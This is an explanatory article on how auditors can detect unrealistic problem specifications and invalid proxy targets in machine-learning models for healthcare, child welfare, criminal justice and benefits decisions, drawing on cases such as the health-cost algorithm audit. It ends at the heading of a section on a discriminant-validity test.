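# Detecting an unrealistic problem specification before a machine-learning model is used in high-stakes decisions

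## What a problem specification is and how it can be unrealistic

In supervised machine learning, developers gather past cases with recorded outcomes, and an algorithm fits a function that predicts the outcome from the other facts about each case. Hospitals, courts, lenders and public agencies use these models to help decide who gets medical care, bail, a loan or a benefit, and whom investigators should visit. Before anyone trains such a model, someone has to state what it should predict, for whom, from which data, how well, and for which decision. That statement is the problem specification, and researchers usually call the work of arriving at it problem formulation.

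A specification is unrealistic if no model could meet it as written, or if a model that did meet it would not serve its purpose. The fault exists before any code is written, so in principle people can find it by reading the plan and looking at the data. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) first ask whether the decision, or part of it, can become a prediction problem for which the data contain both a measure of the thing to predict and facts to predict it from. They turn to fairness later, since it is hard to judge whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it measures.

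### From a goal to a decision rule

For example, a city council that wants fewer families to fall into crisis might ask for a model that finds families in need of help. The goal is fewer crises, and the construct is need. A construct is the thing the decision-maker cares about, and it may not be directly measurable. Problems can start with the construct, because the housing department may use "need" to mean rent arrears while the schools use it to mean child neglect.

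No database records need, so the city picks a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. Its choice is whether the social-services office opened a case on the family within twelve months. This variable is a proxy because it stands in for need, an unrecorded construct. A case opens only when the family asks for help or somebody reports it, so a family that hides its trouble counts as not needing help.

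The training labels are the values of the target variable for past families, and they depend partly on how officials recorded each case. One district office may log every phone call as a case while another settles most calls informally. The offices also helped some of these families, which changed what happened to them next. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of analyses written by large language models, treats this decision dependency as a threat to validity, because risk under past decisions can differ from risk under the decision now being considered.

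The next part of the specification is the performance requirement. The council wants nine out of ten flagged families to be ones that would really have had a case opened, but it has not asked whether rent records and school attendance contain enough information for that. The last part is the decision rule, which sets how the score is used. Each month, caseworkers visit the fifty families with the highest scores. If the help they can offer has a year-long waiting list, the visits may prevent very little.

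### Four ways to ask for too much

The outcome a model is meant to predict may not be observed. In child welfare, call workers have to judge how much danger a child faces if the agency takes no further action, and the records cannot show that for a child the agency went on to protect. In other projects, nobody recorded the outcome for anyone.

In other cases a record exists, but the proxy differs from what the model is meant to predict. Developers often train models of reoffending on re-arrests, and Coston and colleagues point out that such a model may look accurate when tested against re-arrests but be quite inaccurate at predicting crime. A health-care algorithm had the same kind of fault because it used the cost of care as a proxy for sickness.

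A specification can also require a level of performance that nobody can reach, or that nobody can demonstrate before the model is used. The required performance may be out of reach because the outcome depends on events that no records contain. If the outcome is very rare, a trial of reasonable length may yield too few cases to tell a good model from a poor one.

Finally, a correct prediction may not help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says that one source of harm in deployed models is that the prediction only informs an institution's decision, which the problem formulation left out. The city's model could rank every family's risk correctly and still change nothing if visits don't help the families at highest risk.

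All four differ from cases where the specification is sound but the model is badly trained. If the best model anyone could build to the same specification would do the job, the specification is not at fault. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that Idaho built in 2011 to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense. Raji and colleagues class this as an implementation failure, a fault in carrying out a plan that may have been reasonable.

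### Impossible tasks

The Idaho case fits into a larger taxonomy by Raji and colleagues. They started from a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, narrowed it to 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by cause. One category, which they divide in two, is the impossible task, where "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work".

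A task is conceptually impossible when there is no plausible connection between the observable data and the target. One example is inferring "criminality" from a person's appearance. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to do this "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology responded in an open letter that the only plausible link between a face and a propensity to crime comes from the biased category of criminality itself.

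A task is practically impossible when the concept is sound but the data needed to represent it cannot be obtained. Crime has a fairly fixed definition, but predictive policing would need accurate records of where and when crimes occur. Victims report crimes unevenly, and police record more crime in the places they patrol. Raji and colleagues hold that accurate data on crime will never exist. That seems right for crime as a whole, but a model of reported car thefts is possible, provided that the specification says the model predicts reported car thefts and the decision needs nothing more.

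Whether a task is practically impossible also depends on who attempts it. The same paper attributes several failed medical projects to the fragmented, billing-centred US health system. One was IBM's attempt to support cancer treatment, in which developers used synthetic patients instead of real ones and the system gave unsafe recommendations. Developers with better medical records might have succeeded.

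The category does not cover every unrealistic specification. Raji and colleagues classify a badly chosen target variable as an engineering failure, presumably because a different target could work, and a correct but useless prediction does not clearly fit anywhere in their scheme. They also warn that arguments that a task is impossible can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, which makes such arguments hard to use in practice without further evidence of failure.

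Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, extends the idea from tasks to products, using the term "Impossible AI" for systems that purport to perform such tasks. The paper's main examples are systems for analyzing emotion or personality, predictive policing, and predicting gender or sexuality. It presents these systems as candidates for a no-go decision, a decision not to build or deploy. Wang and colleagues go further and would presume against all predictive optimization, the use of predictions about individuals to make decisions about them. Sharma also distinguishes two reasons for conceptual failure: the trait may not be valid, as with criminality, or it may be real but not map onto facial features, as with sexuality.

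The extension lacks a test, so an auditor with a particular specification still has to show which link breaks. Sharma takes the examples provisionally from the literature, acknowledges that the classifications are contentious, and does not argue for any of them. Governments have disagreed about them. The final EU AI Act banned emotion recognition at work and in education, with an exemption for criminal investigations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defended some of the same technology as experimental work and attributed its errors to spurious correlations.

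### How teams arrive at a target

Few specifications begin as a document that someone could check in this way. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one took shape. One of the researchers spent six months of 2017 in the data-science team of a large US e-commerce company and conducted more than fifty interviews. The project concerned a subsidiary, called "CarCorp" in the paper, which sold car dealers the details of "leads", people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying.

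The business team first defined a good lead as one the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became to match each lead with the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers had shared their decisions with CarCorp. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting them, and meanwhile both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had and settled on credit scores. By law, CarCorp could not get exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total. Market analysis and trade wisdom put the threshold for approval near 500, so the teams now defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500.

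The models did at best slightly better than a coin flip, and many of the leads fell in a range from 476 to 525, on both sides of the threshold. Adding free tax statistics by postal area did not improve the results. The team considered buying commercial data but decided against it because they could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later, the company halted the project. The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst thought the problem itself was at fault because everyone in the pool had come to CarCorp because of weak credit, and people have weak credit for many reasons that no file captures.

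Each substitution was sensible when the team made it. Poor accuracy stopped the project, and nobody seems to have gone back to ask whether a score above 500 still meant a good lead. If credit scores had been easy to predict, CarCorp might well have used the model, and people it scored below 500 might never have reached a dealer, including any whom a dealer would have financed. This was one project at one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others there. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), based on interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care, found that they too build targets for unobserved constructs from the data they already have.

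Practitioners commonly complain of demands that no model can meet. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang et al., 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 practitioners. In 17 of the studies, practitioners reported that customers, managers or colleagues had unrealistic expectations, such as no false positives at all, or an accuracy that was unachievable with the available data and money. Seventeen studies also reported that vague specifications made it hard to turn business goals into performance metrics.

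These figures count studies, not projects, so they don't show how often specifications are unrealistic. They also give one side's view, because the people who blame the trouble on others' ignorance of AI are mostly developers. Technical training gives little protection against unrealistic specifications. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a specification exercise given to 37 students on a graduate course, all of whom had taken a machine-learning class before. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students defined the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ and others as predicting who *would* receive one.

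### What the usual test measures

Developers normally judge a model by a held-out test. They keep some records out of training, have the model predict the target variable for them, and compare the predictions with the recorded values. Four terms recur in the results, and the city example can illustrate them. Suppose the held-out records cover 10,000 families and the office opened a case on 500 of them.

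The base rate is the share of a population in which the outcome occurs, here 5%.

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.8 means the model ranks four out of five such pairs correctly, and 1 means it ranks them all correctly. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, advise being sceptical of AUC. They show two models with the same AUC. When false alarms must stay below 10% of the negatives, one model finds 80% of the positive cases and the other finds only 50%.

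A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the office should have opened a case on one in five of the families to whom the model gives a probability of 0.2. Calibration alone does not ensure that a model is useful, because a model that gave every family a probability of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated here but would not help the office choose whom to visit.

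Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome really occurs. It depends on the base rate *p*, on the share of positive cases that the model flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and on the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR):

PPV = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

If the city's model flags 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, it flags 400 families correctly and 950 wrongly, for a PPV of about 30%. With a base rate of 0.5% and the same two error rates, PPV drops to about 4%. To reach the 90% PPV the council asked for while still finding those 400 families, the model could wrongly flag no more than 44 of the 9,500 negatives.

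All of these numbers compare the model with the target variable. Suppose the model achieves the impossible and flags exactly the 500 families on whom the office opened a case, so that its AUC is 1 and its PPV is 100%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 10,000 families were in need, and that the office opened cases on only 300 of them, while its other 200 cases were families who were managing. Measured against need, the model has a PPV of 60% and misses 700 of the 1,000 families in need. The held-out test could not reveal this, because officials produced its labels in the same way as the training labels. More held-out records would only measure agreement with those labels more precisely. Passi and Barocas point out that when training and test data carry the same mislabelling, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. Finding out requires information from outside the test.

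### Who does the checking

An internal auditor, employed by the developer, is best placed to do that. This person can read the specification before a model exists, ask the team why it chose the target, and look at the raw records. However, the usual tools do not direct auditors to do this. Coston and colleagues observe that SMACTR, a general framework for internal audits of machine-learning projects, does not focus on validity and may take more time than a small public-sector team has. They also fault checklists of steps to complete before release, because the wording presupposes that there will be a release.

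Outside auditors are more independent, but they see only what the developer, a contract or a court lets them see. In Idaho, officials called the state's formula for assistance limits a trade secret, and the American Civil Liberties Union learned how it worked only after a lawsuit. Even when a developer cooperates, an audit can be slow and narrow. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed with the civil-rights organisation NAACP to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, investigate its lending model for racial discrimination. The investigators tried many combinations of input variables in search of a less discriminatory model. Black and colleagues report that the search took so long that Upstart updated its model before it was finished, and that the search covered only the choice of inputs.

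A public audit office can examine how a government department acted on a prediction, though usually only after the harm is done. Britain's National Audit Office did this for a voice-recognition check that the Educational Testing Service ran on English-language tests taken by foreign students. The check classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The audit office found that the Home Office had started cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to validate these results and had not yet sought an expert opinion.

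Regulators can step in earlier where the law allows, but what they see depends on what their rules require. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical-device software heavily emphasize product performance. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it examines a system largely through the seller's claims. Canada has required an impact assessment from government agencies that use algorithms since 2019. The British government's Data Ethics Framework has project teams assess themselves on user needs, unintended consequences and bias in the data, but Coston and colleagues found that it omits core validity issues such as proxy outcomes.

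## Whether the recorded target stands for the real goal

The city council in the earlier example cannot find out whether case openings stand for need by collecting more records of them. Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists have long had the same difficulty because they cannot directly observe qualities such as intelligence or ideology, so they test their measures against information from other sources. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought those tests into machine learning, where developers had relied mainly on testing models on held-out data.

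Jacobs and Wallach start from the premise that every proxy rests on assumptions about how it relates to the construct. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a person's social and economic position relative to others. A team that measures it by income has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that status equals income and that the income records are accurate. The first assumption fails for an artist with great wealth and a low income. Construct validity is how well a measure captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, so a team has to argue for it with evidence rather than treat it as a yes-or-no check.

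Random error makes a measure unreliable, but a larger dataset helps to average it out. Systematic error does more harm because it makes the measure invalid, and more data doesn't fix it. For example, if someone measures a person's height many times with a ruler, small random errors cancel out in the average. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, and averaging over more profiles doesn't remove that difference.

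### Checks on the target before training

The easiest check is face validity, or whether the recorded values look plausible to someone who knows the work. The city's auditor could pull the files of thirty families with an opened case and thirty without, and ask an experienced caseworker to read them. Values that make no sense to the caseworker count against the target. Passing is only weak evidence for the target, because teams rarely choose one that looks absurd. Income and arrests, for example, look like reasonable signs of status and crime, respectively. Coston and colleagues compare face validity to a statistical test that can reject a measure but never confirm it.

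Content validity concerns whether the target covers all of the construct and nothing else. The auditor can check this without outcome data by comparing a written definition of the construct with an account of how each record is created. Income omits the wealth, education and occupation that are also part of socioeconomic status. Arrest records omit crimes that never led to an arrest and include false arrests. If departments disagree about the construct, as the housing department and the schools did about "need", Jacobs and Wallach would let the project continue as long as the team states which meaning it is using.

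A target can also include the right factors but combine them wrongly. Many US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One widely used version treats a pupil's score as roughly the district average plus the weighted effects of present and past teachers, although for many pupils the relationship is probably more complicated. Checking content validity is limited because it relies on whoever defines the construct. It can show that the target differs from the construct, but not by how much or whom the difference affects.

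To measure the gap, the auditor needs a second measure of the same construct for the same people. The extent to which the two measures agree is called convergent validity. Disagreement that nobody can justify counts against the target, as when a value-added model gave a low score to Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all rated her highly. Agreement may mislead, because both measures can have the same fault. Scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending, would probably correlate with scores from other tools trained on arrests, but that correlation would not be evidence about crimes that led to no arrest. In the city, school referrals would be a poor second measure because they cause the office to open cases. A survey of a few hundred households would cost more but would include families who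 never asked for help.

An auditor tests predictive validity using facts that should go along with the construct but were not used to build the measure. If case openings reflect need, families with an opened case should suffer more evictions and emergency hospital visits than other families. These events may also predate the case. A held-out test does not supply this evidence, because it has the model predict the same target variable again. The absence of the expected relationship counts against the target, but if the relationship is present, the auditor still has to consider other explanations, since poverty alone would raise both evictions and contact with social services. Jacobs and Wallach add a closely related check, hypothesis validity, which is whether the measure reproduces well-supported findings about the construct. They also list discriminant validity, which is about whether the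 measure captures things it should not.

Finally, the auditor can measure the same cases twice. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's income over a rolling month that began just after the claim. Human Rights Watch found that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefit. Recalculating income from data the system already held, with a different start date, would have exposed this. Value-added models have a similar problem. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

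Unstable scores are evidence against a target unless the construct it is meant to measure has changed. Stable scores are much weaker evidence in its favor. A hospital's billing department would get nearly the same cost for a patient if it added up the invoices twice, but cost could still be a bad measure of illness.

Where people assign the labels, the equivalent check is to have two of them rate the same cases independently. Jacobs and Wallach leave this out of their scheme because they consider it less important for quantitative methods. It matters a good deal when a team trains on nurses' triage ratings or radiologists' readings, because low agreement means that the label depends on who assigned it. Even high agreement may only mean that the raters learned the same rules and so overlook the same things.

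### Health cost as a proxy for health need

The best-known audit of a target variable concerns an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The construct was health need, and the target variable was the patient's total medical cost over the following year, which the algorithm predicted from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer had excluded race from the inputs.

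Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained risk scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

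The researchers first checked the algorithm against its own target, cost. At the median score, later care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only this would have found the algorithm well calibrated for both groups.

They then made the same comparison for illness instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of about 26%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier long-term studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponded to a 30% difference in mortality. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same help.

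Both results can be true because equally sick patients at the hospital did not all generate the same cost. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less specialist care and fewer inpatient operations, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

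Checking calibration on cost could not reveal the fault, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives a score of $8,000 to both a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Its predictions match the recorded costs in both groups, so it passes the calibration check. Making the model more accurate cannot help, because the difference in spending is part of what it correctly predicts.

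To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a different selection. Wherever a White patient above the threshold had fewer conditions than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which is not available in advance, so the result is a better measure of the gap than of what a corrected algorithm would achieve.

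The researchers got a more realistic figure by training three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target variable, and testing them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model, the table shows what the highest-risk patients, those at or above the 97th percentile, accounted for.

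| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly on every outcome, while the share of Black patients nearly doubled. The models may have been less similar than that, since the one trained on chronic conditions captured about two-fifths more of those conditions than the one trained on total cost. But a team would have seen this difference only if it had scored its models on illness, which the industry did not do. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted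 cost.

Human review did little to correct the fault. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from each band of the score, in the same proportions as the real enrolment, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The excess was 48,772 conditions. Together they replaced cost as the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They didn't change the inputs or the training process, so the result is strong evidence that the target was the problem.

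Most of this audit required a finished algorithm, but before training began, anyone with a table of patients' past costs, diagnoses and race could have computed the $1,801 gap that explains the result. The comparison would have been an obvious one, since researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs.

It is less clear whether the standard checks would have led anyone to make it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation of construct or predictive validity would have cleared cost as a reliable, well-measured target, and that the objection to cost is ethical. Jacobs and Wallach use the same algorithm as an example of a target that fails on content, discriminant and predictive validity. Much of the disagreement depends on how the auditor runs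 the check. Cost rises with illness across all patients, so a check that pools everyone, such as a single correlation, would probably have missed the problem. The problem appears when the auditor compares groups at the same level of illness, but the definition of predictive validity doesn't specify which groups to compare.

A chronic condition counted in the audit only if a doctor had diagnosed it, so patients with poor access to care may have had more illness than their records show. The true gap would then be larger than the measured one. The researchers also accepted, without testing it, the health systems' assumption that the patients in greatest need would benefit most from the programme.

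### From one audit to a procedure

Two years later, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) set out a procedure based on this audit and on later work with hospitals, insurers and regulators. An organisation lists all its algorithms, screens each one, retrains or suspends those that fail, and puts someone in charge of repeating the process. The main step is screening, which compares the "ideal target", what the algorithm should predict given the decision it informs, with the "actual target", the variable it predicts. According to the playbook, no automated check can reveal a mismatch between the two, because someone has to state the ideal target first.

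Even finding out what an algorithm predicts can be hard. In the playbook's worked example, the head of a population-health team says that the algorithm predicts "risk". Its actual target is one year of medical spending, which is disclosed only in the developer's promotional material. An auditor should therefore keep asking until someone can name the dataset column that the algorithm predicts.

The playbook's table lists six ordinary mismatches between the real goal and the recorded target. Clinics want to predict which patients will choose to miss an appointment, but they train on all missed appointments, including those of patients who could not get there. Teams that want to predict the onset of a disease train on its billing code, which depends on the doctor's quality and the hospital's billing habits. All six examples have a "high" rating for risk of bias, so the table gives little guidance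 on what an acceptable proxy looks like.

For a target that looks doubtful, the playbook prescribes a chart. The auditor ranks people by the algorithm's score along the horizontal axis and plots the average of the ideal target on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. If the lines diverge, people with the same score have different needs. Little has to change for this to work before training:

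1. Write down the decision and the ideal target without looking at which variables are available.
2. Name the recorded variable that the team plans to predict, and list everything that affects whether and how it gets recorded.
3. Use that list to choose groups for whom the record might mean something different, such as patients without a car or families who do not speak the local language.
4. Find several other measures of the ideal target in the data, or collect them for a sample.
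5. Compare the planned target across the groups among people who are alike on each of those measures.

The fourth step uses several measures because each has faults. Blood pressure depends less on judgement than a diagnosis does, but a clinic can measure it only in people who attend. A noisy measure can also create a false gap between groups. If one group is sicker on average, two people from different groups with the same recorded number of illnesses may not be equally ill. A gap that appears across diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure is less likely to result from a fault in any one of them.

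The right comparison depends on the decision. One of the playbook's partners was an academic medical centre that sorted emergency patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a set of rules that combines a nurse's judgement with a forecast of the resources a patient will use. The medical centre worried that the forecast was a biased stand-in for urgency. The auditors asked emergency physicians and nurses which conditions they would never want to miss, and translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records. Because missing an emergency does more harm than an unnecessary initial assessment, they measured the share of critical cases that the index caught. That share was higher among White patients than among Black patients.

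The procedure takes more work than a typical checklist. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes, in its opening stage on model design, the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The question comes at the right time, but a team that finds cost plausible can simply answer yes. It is harder to approve the target without scrutiny when the team has to chart cost against illness.

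If the target fails, the playbook recommends trying a label closer to the ideal target first, then collecting new data, and suspending the algorithm if neither is enough. For the cost algorithm, better labels were already in the same records, but many agencies have no such alternative.

### Foster-care placement as a proxy for harm

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers receive reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. The real concern is harm to the child, but removal is a decision by the authorities, and it may reflect how they see a family as well as what happens in it.

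Coston and colleagues describe how Vaithianathan and colleagues defended the target with a check of predictive validity. Vaithianathan's team compared the removal-risk scores from the time of each referral with later hospital records. The scores also identified children at heightened risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay because of injury. The team concluded that foster care placement is a reasonable proxy for child harm and a credible outcome for training such models.

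The check's strength is that hospital staff record injuries for their own purposes. An association between the scores and hospital injuries therefore makes it unlikely that the tool predicts only the child-welfare agency's habits.

An overall association between predicted removal risk and injury is not enough to justify removal as the target. Health cost would have passed a similar test, since patients with high predicted costs were generally sicker. The auditors found the fault only when they compared illness between groups with the same score. The equivalent here would be to compare injuries between Black and White children, or between poor and better-off children, with the same predicted removal risk.

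Injuries also reflect only part of what call workers have to consider, which includes long-term neglect as well as immediate danger. A neglected child may never arrive at a hospital with an injury, and many injuries are accidental. If poor families live in more dangerous housing and also have more contact with public agencies, poverty could make the scores correlate with injuries even where no parent has harmed a child. Removing a child from the home also changes the child's later risk of injury.

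An auditor could reduce these doubts by separating injuries that doctors consider suspicious from ordinary accidents, although doctors' suspicions may also vary with the family. Measures of neglect, such as untreated illness or severe weight loss, would cover some of the harm that injuries miss. If the results held within each group and for several kinds of harm, they would support placement as a target much more strongly than the injury result alone does.

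### Arrest as a proxy for offending

According to Jacobs and Wallach, COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Coston and colleagues cite a large body of work that finds racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates. A target that misses some crimes might still rank people correctly if police missed them at the same rate for everyone, but these disparities make that doubtful.

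Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 from each commit a new offence. Police arrest 100 of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 60 in the second, so the re-arrest rates are 10% and 6%. A perfectly calibrated model of re-arrest will assign the first neighbourhood a risk two-thirds higher, even though people from both reoffend at the same rate. If police instead caught a smaller share of offenders in the first neighbourhood than in the second, the model would rate the second as riskier. An auditor should therefore measure the direction of the bias for each place and type of offence rather than assume it.

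Measuring the gap between arrests and offences requires a count of offences that does not depend on arrests. Victim surveys provide one, as do police reports in which a victim describes the offender, even if the police never find that person. An auditor can use such reports to calculate how often offences by each group lead to an arrest. Both sources omit crimes without an identifiable victim, such as drug possession, and police reports also omit crimes that victims do not report.

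Developers sometimes restrict the target to arrests for violent crime, where police may have less discretion. This probably reduces the distortion from patrolling some areas more heavily. It does not remove differences in how often police solve reported violent crimes, so the narrower target needs the same comparison. It also leaves fewer positive cases for training the model.

The dispute is partly about what the decision is for. Coston and colleagues describe judges in pre-trial hearings as weighing the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. If arrest is the outcome the law requires judges to consider, then it is the real target and not a proxy. But few people would defend detaining someone because police are likely to arrest them, regardless of any crime they might commit. If a specification uses arrest as its construct, it should make this explicit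 so that judges do not read the score as a measure of danger.

### Targets with no agreed measure

Every check so far has used a second measure that the auditor trusts more than the target, but there may be no such measure for emotion. A developer who wants software to recognise anger in faces typically trains it on photographs that viewers have labelled "angry", or on actors posing anger. These labels record what viewers think they see or what people believe anger looks like, not whether the person in the photograph felt angry. People scowl when they concentrate, and angry people sometimes keep a straight face.

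To test convergent validity as Jacobs and Wallach define it, an auditor needs a comparison measure that has already been validated. The auditor could ask the people photographed what they felt, or record their heart rate. If the results disagree with the labels, it is unclear which are wrong, because people misreport their feelings and a racing heart has many causes. High agreement between viewers doesn't show that the labels are correct either, since viewers may share the same stereotype. The specification could instead be changed to target something measurable, such as the word most viewers would choose for a face. But an employer screening applicants wants to know about the applicants themselves, and viewers' choice of word is a poor substitute for that.

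Expert labels can differ from the real goal, even though developers often call them "ground truth". The *Playbook* gives the example of an algorithm trained to reproduce radiologists' grades of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, which follow the standard Kellgren-Lawrence scale. The ideal target is the severity of the disease. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved patients, so a model that matched the radiologists perfectly would miss them too. The auditor can detect this by comparing the grades with the pain patients report.

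A label can also be less reliable than the judgment the same expert would make in practice. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the information available to a model from the context that only the human decision-maker has. For example, a physician may use an electrocardiogram taken minutes earlier, and a social worker may draw on what a caller said. If a hospital has doctors label images without seeing the patient or the patient's history, the labels record judgments made under conditions in which those doctors would not normally make decisions. An auditor should ask who produced the labels, what they could see at the time, and whether they would act on that information alone.

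The same confusion can make experts look worse than they are. Guerdan and colleagues note that researchers usually judge doctors, judges and algorithms by their accuracy on the recorded labels, even though the professionals pursue broader goals. In the care-management programme, the cost label would have counted a doctor's decision to enrol a very sick patient with low costs as an error. Guerdan and colleagues also re-examined earlier experiments on people who decide with an algorithm's help, and found that only a small fraction of the experiments covered problems of this kind. Claims that a model outperforms experts therefore need the same scrutiny as the target.

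### When the target sits in a prompt

An agency can now skip training a model by giving a general language model its case notes and asking it to rate each family's need from 1 to 10. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* includes predictions from generative AI in its framework, and the question of whether the target stands for the real goal applies to them too, though the target is harder to find. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* covers the case where a language model writes the analysis, and there the target at least appears as a named variable. When the model scores cases directly, need is defined only by the prompt, any scoring rubric supplied with it, and whatever the model learned about "need" from its training text.

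Researchers have begun to apply measurement theory to a related practice, using one language model to grade another's output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) evaluates these "LLM judges" with Jacobs and Wallach's scheme, which includes content, convergent and predictive validity and the stability of repeated scores. It treats construct validity as dependent on context. By that standard, evidence that a model grades essays or chatbot answers well does not carry over to a child-welfare office's notes, so the office would have to produce its own evidence.

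Most of the checks transfer with small changes. For content validity, the auditor compares the rubric with the agency's definition of need. A rubric that awards points for previous contact with social services reintroduces the case-opening problem, and there is no training label to reveal it. If there is no rubric, nobody has written down what the score means, and the auditor can reasonably pause the audit until someone does.

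Repeated measurement is easier with a language model, because the auditor can submit the same notes a hundred times, reword the prompt without changing its meaning, or reorder the notes. Large changes in the score count against the system. Identical answers to an identical prompt are only weak evidence in its favor, because the operator can often produce them by turning off the randomness in the model's output. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence, because they may have learned from much of the same text.

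To check convergent validity, the auditor needs ratings from people who know more than the notes contain, such as caseworkers who have visited the families. A caseworker who only reads the same file will miss what it omits. To check predictive validity, the auditor has to follow the families over time and compare later evictions or hospital visits across groups with the same score, as in the *Playbook*'s chart. Face validity deserves even less trust than usual here, because a language model can attach a fluent explanation to any score, and a reader may find it convincing whether or not the score measures need.

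The agency also has to repeat the checks more often with a prompted model than with a conventional one, which keeps its target until someone retrains it. An official who edits one sentence of the rubric, or a supplier who replaces the underlying model, may change what the score measures, even though the new scores will still run from 1 to 10.

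## Whether a trained model predicts something other than intended

A model trained on a target that seems sound can still mostly detect something else. Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applications from women's colleges. St George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned to screen out women and racial minorities from past decisions. In the city example, a model trained on case openings might mainly identify families who already deal with social services, and a held-out test would not reveal this.

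Discriminant validity requires that a measure not capture things it should not. Auditors have usually checked it by comparing correlations, with no rule for how large a difference has to be. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns the requirement into a statistical test. The test needs a trained model, but a quick prototype built to the planned specification would be enough.

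### How the test works

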